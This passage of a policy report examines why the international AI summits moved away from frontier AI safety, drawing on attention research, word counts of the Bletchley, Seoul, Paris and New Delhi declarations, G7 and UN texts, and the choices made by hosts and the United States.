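A before-and-after survey cannot isolate the effect of the pandemic. Wildfires in Australia and school strikes over the climate also happened between the two surveys and may have offset a loss of concern. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in the UK. Catastrophic AI risk is a newer subject, so concern about it may be less settled.

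Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

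*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier poster on the project, describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In the longitudinal survey, people who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. Tracking changes in the same people matters because a comparison between people could simply reflect that some worry more about everything.

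The changes from day to day were small. The supplementary tables to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* compare survey answers with the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases. For each one-unit rise in that logarithm, worry about climate change rose by 0.01 points, how much people thought about it fell by 0.01, and worry about the economy rose by 0.06. As news coverage of COVID-19 increased, coverage of the economy also grew, while coverage of climate change and terrorism shrank. As in Zhu's study of the Gulf conflict and the recession, the subject with a clear causal link to the crisis gained attention.

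The evidence on worry is mixed. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analyses nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022 and finds fewer expressions of fear and anxiety when COVID-19 was surging. The association was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. This result may differ from the surveys because people do not post about everything that worries them. But *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* also reports that people perceived less risk from air pollution during the pandemic. Lower exposure to pollution and greater trust in the government did not explain the change.

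*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) found the opposite pattern in Ukraine. It surveyed 2,014 adults by telephone in autumn 2023, during the full-scale Russian invasion. People who said the war had changed their lives completely had 2.35 times the odds of being highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with those it had affected least. The survey took place only once, with no pre-war comparison, so it cannot show that the war caused the concern. It does make it hard to argue that a severe threat always drives out concern about a more distant one.

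Attention fell more consistently. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined all the links that US Facebook users shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Users shared 80 per cent less content about climate change as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

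Governments may care more about whether people support policies than about how worried they are, and experiments on support have had mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe one in which European respondents supported climate policies less when the researchers also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. In another, the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. A competing subject can therefore sometimes weaken support for action, even if people remain worried.

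### Why officials' working time is different

A survey respondent can rate two risks 9 out of 10 each, but an official who spends an extra hour on one subject has an hour less for the others. Suppose a ministry has three officials who each work on AI for 40 hours a week. Before a summit with two subjects, they spend 60 hours a week on frontier security and 60 on the other subject. The host then adds five subjects, each needing 12 hours of preparation a week. If the officials divide the remaining time equally between the original two, frontier security gets 30 hours. The officials could be as worried about catastrophic risk as before, in which case a survey of their concerns would show no change even though the time for security had halved.

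The finding that public attention is limited is therefore more relevant to the summits than the finding that worry is not limited. But tweets and news articles are a poor measure of diplomatic work, because people on social media change subjects on their own, while a minister can order a team to stay on security and leave the other subjects to colleagues.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI systems as human, similarly argues that the Zurich experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. An agenda could do this even if nobody became less concerned about those harms.

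A minister who worries about catastrophic risk can still increase the staff time spent on it by protecting the security team from other tasks or hiring more people. However, hiring takes months, and a small country may have few specialists to hire. The number of staff is therefore close to fixed in the weeks before a summit but can change over several years.

Public concern may do little to bring about such changes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. It concludes from message tests with 1,063 people and earlier evidence that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as job loss. If so, a government could let its security work shrink without much public objection, even if polls showed steady concern about catastrophe.

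Concerned officials may also stop too early. Weber uses the term "single action bias" for people's tendency to take one step against a risk and then no more, perhaps because the first step makes them feel less worried. Among the Argentine farmers, those who could store grain were less likely to use irrigation or buy crop insurance. If governments behave similarly, signing a voluntary declaration could reduce the pressure for a stronger agreement. This could happen after a narrow summit as well as a broad one, so later inaction would not by itself show that other subjects had displaced security.

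None of these experiments tested diplomats. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* comes somewhat closer because it reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. But these officials do not negotiate international agreements, and their opinions do not show how a foreign ministry divides its time. Researchers could test this more directly in negotiation exercises for trainee diplomats. They could give every team the same staff and hours, add extra subjects for a randomly chosen half of the teams, and compare how long the teams worked on frontier security and how strong their agreed commitments were.

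## What the summit declarations say, counted and compared

Unlike surveys of public concern, summit declarations show the wording diplomats were willing to accept. The four declarations are short enough to compare word by word. The counts below use the final texts of the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government; the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024); the Paris statement of the AI Action Summit (2025); and the New Delhi Declaration, as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

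### Word counts

The counts cover the body of each text and leave out titles, headings and lists of signatories. A family includes all forms of a word, so "inclusive" covers "inclusivity". "Security" covers "cybersecurity" but not "secure", and "safe" does not cover "safeguards". The rate per 1,000 words is

rate = 1,000 × uses ÷ length of the text in words

The Bletchley Declaration contains "safe" or "safety" 15 times in about 1,135 words, a rate of 13.2 per 1,000 words. The table gives each rate, with the number of uses in brackets.

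| Word family | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 891 |
| safe, safety | 13.2 (15) | 17.6 (12) | 7.5 (6) | 0 |
| risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| catastrophic | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| frontier | 7.0 (8) | 2.9 (2) | 0 | 0 |
| security | 1.8 (2) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 (2) |
| innovation, innovative | 1.8 (2) | 7.3 (5) | 3.8 (3) | 4.5 (4) |
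| inclusive, inclusivity | 5.3 (6) | 7.3 (5) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| development, developmental | 4.4 (5) | 10.3 (7) | 10.1 (8) | 13.5 (12) |
| interoperability, interoperable | 0 | 1.5 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| access, accessible | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 1.3 (1) | 7.9 (7) |
| adopt, adoption | 0 | 1.5 (1) | 1.3 (1) | 7.9 (7) |

"Risk" and "frontier" became less frequent at each summit until they disappeared, but "safety" was most frequent in Seoul. Much of that peak came from set phrases. Of the 12 uses in the Seoul Declaration, four are in the names of other documents or meetings, and five group safety with innovation and inclusivity. "Innovation" and "inclusivity" appear only in that grouping. In Paris, two of the six uses of "safety" refer to the earlier summits and their achievements.

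The increased use of the word "development" means less than it seems to, because the word has several senses. Only two of its 12 uses in the New Delhi text refer to economic or social development. The others refer to skills, scientific research, or building AI systems and online platforms.

"Access" and "adoption" are better signs of the new agenda. Together they appear 14 times in the New Delhi text, or 15.7 times per 1,000 words, which is almost exactly the rate of "risk" in the Bletchley Declaration. These two word families were added to the count after reading the New Delhi text, so they were bound to make it look distinctive. But the innovation and inclusion families, which Seoul had put beside safety, were also less frequent in New Delhi than in Seoul, so the whole series doesn't fit the idea that those two subjects gradually replaced safety.

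### The New Delhi wording

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". This is true of the full text, which also doesn't contain "safe", "frontier" or "catastrophic".

On security, the governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". In Bologa's shortened quotation, "important" describes the security aspects themselves, but the governments applied it only to understanding them better. They also recognised industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest", and the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

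The passage names no specific danger. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, described the declaration as cautious about risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but none of these is in the text.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the two earlier texts. None of the four was binding, so the change is in how often the drafters said so.

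The drafters had settled the wording before the summit opened. A revised draft dated 10 February, circulated to EU delegations in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already lacked the words "risk" and "safety". The final text corrects some spelling and grammar and adds the endorsers, but its substance is the same. Competition for leaders' time during the summit week therefore cannot have removed the words, though the other six subjects may have crowded them out of an earlier draft.

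Two substitutions look more deliberate. The leaders in Seoul and the signatories in Paris both used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which also appears in the title of a 2024 UN resolution on AI. In New Delhi it became "secure, trustworthy and robust". The working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page about the summit, but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Replacing one short word with another saves no space and little time, so limited attention doesn't explain these changes well.

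### How much space security received

Word counts can miss passages that discuss a subject in other words, so the next table measures the passages mainly about safety or security, including those about frontier AI.

| Declaration | Words on safety or security (approximate) | Share of the text | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 465 | 41% | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation |
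| Seoul (leaders) | 115 | 17% | None in particular |
| Paris | 70 | 9% | Harm to the reliability of information |
| New Delhi | 100 | 11% | None in particular |

Sorting the passages takes some judgement. One more sentence in the Bletchley text could reasonably count, which would raise its share to 45 per cent. The Seoul figure leaves out the ministers' separate, more detailed statement.

By this measure, security had slightly more space in New Delhi than in Paris, even though the New Delhi text never used the word "safety". But it still had far less than at Bletchley, about 100 words compared with about 465. If T is the length of the whole text, the formula for attention, A = s × T, can be used to split this loss of about 365 words into two parts. If security had kept its 41 per cent share from Bletchley, it would have received about 365 words in the shorter New Delhi text. The shorter text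 therefore accounts for about 100 of the lost words, and the smaller share for about 265.

The security section also has slightly more than an equal share of the words in the New Delhi declaration's seven thematic sections, at 16 per cent of about 625. Only the section on access to AI resources is longer. These lengths do not support the third premise of the displacement claim, that frontier security loses more than other items do.

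The content gives it more support. The sections on skills, science and energy each address a recognisable problem, but the security section does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Division into seven subjects can explain why that section is short, but not why it is vague, since the Bletchley sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" has only 22 words. A government may have objected to more specific wording, or the host may have preferred to leave it out. Agreeing on a contentious sentence may also take far more negotiating time than its length suggests.

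### A dataset that combines several documents

A table of word counts on Abraham's page also makes the decline look much steeper. It lists 82 uses of "safety" or "safe" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi. Its counts for "risk" are 57, 26, 1 and 0.

The Bletchley figures cannot come from the declaration alone, which has 15 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 18 of "risk". Abraham describes the source as "major outcome documents", which seem to include two others. "Risk" appears about 34 times in the British chair's summary of the summit and 5 times in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on a plan by some governments and companies to test new models. Together with the declaration's 18, these make 57. The Seoul figures also seem to combine several texts, but the Paris and New Delhi figures each match a single declaration.

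Combining documents changes the direction of one trend as well as the size of the numbers. In the dataset, uses of "safety" fall by more than half between Bletchley and Seoul, but in the declarations the rate rises by a third. Abraham calculates a fall of 84.2 per cent from Seoul to Paris, but between the two declarations the number of uses fell by 50 per cent and the rate by 57 per cent. The dataset also records no words beginning with "open" in the New Delhi text, which contains "open-source". The direction of change from Seoul onwards is right, but comparing the figure of 82 with New Delhi's zero means comparing a set of documents with a single one.

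The extra Bletchley documents are still useful, because a declaration contains only what every signatory accepted. In the chair's summary, the UK government listed more ambitious policies that participants had discussed and agreed to take up again at the summits in Korea and France. Some participants suggested that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal basis. Others proposed that developers should in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The later declarations include none of these proposals, which fits the displacement claim, although a proposal raised at one meeting was not necessarily close to agreement.

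### The small role of interoperability

The word "interoperability" appears only once in the four declarations, though critics of broad agendas sometimes list it with innovation and inclusion as a subject that displaces safety. The leaders in Seoul used it in connection with AI's benefits as well as its risks. The signatories in Paris had a related aim, which was to align existing efforts and avoid duplication.

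The term was more common in the discussions around the declarations. The Bletchley chair's summary has a section on it, which records calls from some participants for interoperable frameworks to reduce the risks of frontier AI. In that sense, the term is part of frontier security rather than a competing priority.

### G7 statements from 2023 to 2026

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is a useful comparison because its membership did not grow. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the group's statements on AI over about a decade.

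In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code includes testing for biological threats and for models' ability to copy themselves. The G7's 2024 documents gave more space to benefits but still dealt with risks, and even a paper on AI and tourism had several pages on them.

The leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity, issued in Canada in June 2025, does not contain the word "safety". Its main concerns are the strain AI puts on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology. An annex sets out how small and medium-sized businesses can adopt AI. The statement mentions neither AI-assisted biological threats nor deepfake fraud.

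The same seven governments shifted their focus from model evaluations to business adoption in two years. New members with other priorities cannot explain that shift, which makes it less likely that wider participation alone changed the AI summits. However, the documents are of different kinds, and a code of conduct for developers will naturally contain more about testing than a leaders' statement about prosperity.

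Over a longer period, Kraus also describes a return to earlier attitudes. G7 statements were mostly enthusiastic about AI between 2016 and 2018, and became cautious in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. If caution peaked that year, any series that begins at Bletchley will show a decline, even if governments have only returned to their usual level.

Frontier AI returned to the leaders' texts in 2026. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued at Evian, France, on 17 June, refers to the "rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models" and assigns finance ministers and central bank governors work in response. The leaders wanted officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).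 This focus is narrower than the 2023 concern with weapons and self-copying models, but the subject did return to a broad economic agenda within a year.

The Evian summit also shows that a subject's share of commitments can mislead. Digital subjects made up 47 per cent of the leaders' commitments in 2025 but a smaller share in 2026, according to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto. The group attributed the fall largely to the high total number of commitments and to other crises, and judged the 2026 digital commitments stronger in substance.

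### The mandate of the UN Global Dialogue

The UN's broad forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in July 2026. The General Assembly set the forum's mandate in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The mandate is relevant here because it came between the Paris and New Delhi summits and had to be acceptable to far more states than either summit's declaration.

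The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and a summary in Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* give these themes, in order:

1. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
2. Building AI capacity in developing countries
3. The social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
4. The interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches
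5. Human rights
6. Transparency, accountability and robust human oversight
7. Open-source software, open data and open AI models

Safety is the first of the Dialogue's seven themes and interoperability the fourth, but the Dialogue need not spend more time on one than the other. Safety's nominal share is the same as the security pillar's in New Delhi. Human oversight, the sixth theme, could include loss of control, but no theme is specifically about frontier AI or catastrophic harm. The United Nations' press release on the vote, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, summarized the purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides, omitting safety.

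A July 2025 draft from the UN General Assembly limited the Dialogue and its scientific panel to non-military AI. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) included a similar note, which described the earlier summits as limited in the same way. A low count of words about weapons is therefore partly due to governments' agreement to exclude military AI, although these forums could still discuss a civilian model that helps terrorists make a weapon.

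The UN mandate still includes the word "safe", and 193 states raised no formal objection to it. A broad agenda with wide membership can evidently include the language of safety, so the loss of that language at New Delhi must be partly due to circumstances particular to that summit.

### What the counts cannot show

Safety work can continue after declarations stop mentioning it. A word count of the New Delhi declaration would not show that the summit still included the presentation of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), or that its working group on safe and trusted AI, led by India, Brazil and Japan, had met for two days in Chennai in December 2025.

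Kraus listed other work in 2025, including joint tests by several national AI institutes and a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, but considered such examples increasingly rare. They weaken the case for inferring a decline in work from words missing in the declarations, but they don't show that the total amount of work stayed the same.

Diplomats also choose words for political effect. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Some American Republicans, Kraus explains, regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, and a text without the phrase may be easier for their government to sign. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris one. Choosing the word "security" can even accompany a narrower focus on severe dangers, as when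 the renamed British institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

Uses of "safe" and "safety" in the declarations fell from 15 to none, while "security" and "secure" together appeared twice in each of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations and three times in New Delhi's. If the declarations had only replaced "safety" with "security", uses of "security" and "secure" should have risen much more.

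More elaborate methods can deal with synonyms. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents from the EU, the UN and other international bodies. A legal researcher labelled the ideas in six of them by hand, and a topic model grouped sentences in all 13 by subject. The study did not include the summit declarations, which are so short that a close reading may be more reliable than a topic model.

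The final texts cannot show how negotiators spent their time, so the fall in security's share does not by itself establish that other topics displaced it.

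## Why hosts and major powers changed the agenda

The government that hosts an AI summit has more influence over its subject than any other participant. It picks the theme, the guests and the working groups, and its officials circulate the draft joint text. No permanent secretariat carries an agenda from one summit to the next. The Centre for the Governance of AI post *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, January 2025) called for a regular schedule, a focused scope and a more transparent way of choosing hosts.

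At Bletchley, governments agreed that South Korea and France would host the next two summits, but no agreed scope required either to keep to the subject of the first. Hosts have used this freedom differently. According to CSIS, the British limited their summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while the French brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, complains that the organisation of the summits is opaque and that the agenda "bends erratically to the will of individual state and corporate actors".

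A host has less control over the joint text, because other governments can refuse to sign it. Officials negotiate most of a summit text in advance and put brackets around the passages they cannot agree on, as Worldcrunch explained after the Paris meeting. When a government objects to a sentence, the host can delete it or lose that government's signature. A host that wants many signatories will therefore tend to delete contentious passages, even if the programme is broad.

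### What each host decided

South Korea was the first host to add to the agenda, putting innovation and inclusivity beside safety. Its meeting stayed small, with one day of talks and about 30 governments. Only 11 signatories, mostly Western, endorsed the leaders' declaration, so the arrival of many new members with other priorities cannot explain the change.

France made a larger change. In March 2024 President Macron put Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business executive, in charge of the next summit, and five contact groups began work on its five themes that summer, according to a handbook by the French United Nations association, AFNU (2025). On 19 July Bouverot said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's title partly because the word "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back. They chose "action" to show,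 after two summits, that governments were not meeting for the sake of it.

Bouverot named public-interest AI as the main deliverable, meaning help for countries without a strong technology sector to get computing power, data and practical training. She said people asked her for these wherever she travelled. She doubted that a summit about frontier models or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, would mean much to ordinary citizens. She thought they would care more about detecting cancer or improving education.

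The AI Action Summit made safety part of the theme of trust. Its press kit called safety and security "central to trust", and trust a prerequisite for the overarching aim of public-interest AI. Bouverot did not want further voluntary commitments, but she planned to take stock of the existing ones and continue the work on testing with the network of safety institutes.

India divided its summit among seven working groups. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, described three aims to Transformer: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. The group on safe and trusted AI was to produce the Trusted AI Commons and a global governance framework. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving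 its performance in under-represented languages. Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that these commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

### What the dates rule out

Kraus considers the Trump administration's influence the main reason democracies retreated from AI safety, but adds that it cannot explain the French shift, which began earlier.

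| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About mid-2022 | France proposes extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models |
| June 2023 | The French AI company Mistral raises €105 million |
| Late 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose the act's rules for general-purpose models |
| May 2024 | The Seoul summit adds innovation and inclusivity |
| Summer 2024 | Five contact groups start preparing the Paris summit |
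| 19 July 2024 | Bouverot explains why the summit is no longer called a safety summit |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 30 January 2025 | Date on a leaked draft of the Paris statement |
| 7 February 2025 | The Council of the EU circulates the statement for adoption |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance speaks in Paris |

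France had chosen the name, the themes and the main deliverable at least three months before the election. Bouverot said in July that nobody knew what the result would be. Outsiders had noticed the new direction by then. In the subtitle of *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published that month by the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget (2024) advised Paris to hone its "alternative vision".

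Vance's speech came too late to shape the AI Action Summit statement, which the Council had already sent to delegations in the form that leaders were due to adopt. He told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The speech may have influenced later meetings. A year later in New Delhi, another American official described it as an attempt to refocus the conversation.

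The timing is consistent with American influence on how far safety fell on the agenda. In July 2024 Bouverot still planned to review the Seoul commitments, and in January 2025 Dennis and colleagues expected safety to remain a core component of the summit. But the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, reports that participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on company frameworks and security threats in hotels around the city.

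France had five themes throughout those months, so the number of subjects cannot explain why the programme differed from the plan. The change in Washington may explain it. It is also possible that the organisers had never given the review much priority, and that Bouverot made it sound more important than it was when speaking to a Washington audience.

### The reported American condition

According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had set conditions for the joint statement, which was not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If this is accurate, a major power asked for the removal of existential risk, the subject on which the displacement claim depends, and more negotiating time would not have kept it in.

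The final statement met only one of the three conditions in full. It does not mention existential risk, but it refers to several UN processes and to AI's effect on the environment. It leaves out climate, however, and treats the environment mainly as a question of energy, according to a commentary from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. France was evidently willing to defy the United States over the UN, but either it was less willing to do so over existential risk or it had never wanted the statement to mention it.

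The leaked draft fits both possibilities. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained in Transformer's *Leaked* that it contained "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent AI. But the draft is dated ten days after Trump took office, so the new administration had time to make its wishes known. A draft from before 20 January would be better evidence, because if it included a passage on existential risk, that would suggest the Americans had the passage removed.

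### Industrial interests and lobbying

France's interest in its own AI industry predates the summit plans. As Kraus recounts, the French government first wanted the EU to regulate general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation. Mistral had meanwhile become France's leading AI company. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, was a former minister for digital affairs and a founding member of Macron's party. He warned in 2023 that the costs of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

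France endorsed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration at about the time it was opposing binding rules in EU negotiations. Its position on the costs of safety may have changed less between the Bletchley and Paris summits than their titles suggest.

The summit also gave France a chance to attract investment. Macron used it to announce €109 billion for French AI, and the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page advertised the country's 600 AI start-ups. India also hoped to attract investment, and Fortune put the boost from its summit at $200 billion. Countries outside the United States and China have particular reason to worry about falling behind. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China 15 per cent.

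The effect of lobbying is harder to show. Kraus says only that it has "likely" helped move policy discussions away from risk. In O's case, a company's lobbying and a governing party's own convictions are almost impossible to separate. Companies can also lobby for safety regulation. Vance told the Paris summit that when a large incumbent asks for it, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

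### The belief that early fears were exaggerated

Some officials thought the danger was smaller than the Bletchley summit had implied. Banners in the main hall in Paris promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction, according to the two RUSI commentaries. Many outside government approved of the change. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green were disappointed by the summit but welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* contends that policymakers had adopted the vague term "AI safety" as a compromise because they were embarrassed to endorse such fears but afraid to dismiss them.

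Bouverot seemed to hold a related view in a podcast she recorded in July 2024, on the day a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. She said chatbots were not critical systems, and that losing access to one would be annoying but would not delay a flight. She thought regulators should look at how particular industries, such as aviation, use the models. Frontier security starts with what a model can do regardless of who uses it, so an official who holds her view has less reason to devote a summit to it.

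Singh acknowledged that the risks were real and gave the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. His remark that "the worst has not come true" in two years is weak evidence for playing the risks down. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, the chance of two years without one would still be about 90 per cent (0.95² ≈ 0.90). At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 98 per cent. A worried official and an unworried one should therefore both expect two years without a catastrophe. Transformer also noted that a week earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

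Justified or not, the belief that the warnings were overdone would reduce the attention given to catastrophic risk, even at a meeting with nothing else on the agenda. The belief may also have been convenient, because a government that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to hold it. Its officials' public statements cannot show whether the hope or the belief came first.

### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

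The two governments had different objections. The United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS.

Britain wanted more about security in the summit statement. A spokesman for the prime minister said the refusal to sign "isn't about the US" and that the text did not reflect British positions on opportunity and security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Five months later a British minister, Twycross (2025), gave much the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found it unclear on global governance and weak on the harder questions of national security. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability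 and cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to the broader subjects.

Observers disagreed about whether to believe Britain's official reason for refusing to sign. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the refusal could be a sign that Britain was willing to defend what it had begun at Bletchley. Refusing also spared Britain from signing a text that its closest ally had rejected. The official reason is at least consistent with British policy at the time, since within days the government renamed its safety institute to emphasise security.

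The American objections count against the participation claim, because the subjects meant to attract more states helped to keep out the United States, the most important one. These subjects had the same effect as the third subject in the bargaining example, which led state N to refuse the package. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Washington would find it easier to accept a narrow process on security than one that also covered diversity and social harms.

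A short text on national security might therefore have suited both Britain and the United States. But the United States had reportedly also ruled out any mention of existential risk, and Vance's speech was hostile to safety regulation in general. A statement about model theft or terrorist misuse would have had a better chance of agreement than one about loss of control.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

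A year later the United States endorsed a declaration with even more backers. The simplest explanation is that it contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. Brookings took the signature as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation but still oppose binding rules and new international bodies.

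The Indian hosts' emphasis on access and adoption also suited the United States, which came to the summit to sell American AI. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the progression from safety to action to impact, though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also announced loans, technical volunteers and other support for countries that buy American AI.

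Relations with the host may also have mattered. On 20 February, the day before the declaration was released, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and supply-chain security, according to ThePrint's *India joins US-led Pax Silica declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026). It would have been awkward for the United States to refuse to sign a new partner's declaration, though this does not show that the two governments traded one signature for the other.

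The declaration also lacked many of the terms the administration disliked. It did acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, as MeriTalk noted, so the United States could tolerate some environmental language. The drafters may have left out "risk" and "safety" to win the American signature, but Singh's comments suggest that the organisers would have needed little persuading.

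### How much scarce attention explains

Limited attention forces a host to choose among subjects, but it does not determine which ones. Paris had plenty of room for meetings, with around 100 side events over about ten days. Places in the main hall were scarce, and the organisers gave them to innovation and investment, while the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room.

Whether fewer subjects would have left more room for frontier security, as the displacement claim implies, depends on which subjects the host would have kept. If France had allowed itself only one theme, it would most likely have chosen public-interest AI, which Bouverot had already called the main deliverable. India would probably have chosen access or economic development. Under these hosts, a shorter agenda might have removed safety from the official programme altogether.

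The treatment of safety also did not track the number of subjects. Seoul added two subjects and kept detailed work on dangerous models. In Paris, safety became less prominent while the number of themes stayed at five. New Delhi had seven working groups, including one on safety, which Transformer considered an improvement on Paris. If a crowded agenda had been the main cause, New Delhi should have treated safety worst.

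The people in charge gave reasons for changing the agenda, whereas crowding can displace a subject without anyone deciding against it. Bouverot said that safety held people back, Singh said that the conversation had moved on, and Kratsios said that fear should give way to hope. Each host and the United States made deliberate choices about its own part, although nobody took a formal decision for the whole summit series.

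Most of the drift therefore had causes other than leaders' limited time. The wish for investment and the belief that the early warnings were exaggerated encouraged hosts to add subjects and give safety less prominence. From 2025, American opposition made it harder to agree on strong language about risk. Limited attention probably explains a smaller part of the drift, mainly why leaders spent so little time on the safety work that France and India kept on their programmes.

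A different host could have given safety more time, but might not have secured an agreement. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies develop almost all frontier systems in the United States and a few in China, so other countries have little leverage to force a global conversation.

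## What happened to the safety commitments already made

Governments and companies made several specific promises at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Their record on those promises gives some evidence of whether anything concrete was lost when later summits broadened their agendas.

| Promise | Made at | Latest known state | Who keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety frameworks | Seoul | 12 of 20 signatories had published by December 2025 | Companies, US state law and an EU code |
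| Companies withhold models whose risks they cannot control | Seoul | Four leading developers had weakened or dropped pause pledges by mid-2026 | Each company's own policy |
| Governments support a scientific report on AI safety | Bletchley | Second edition in February 2026 | A secretariat in Britain and Canada |
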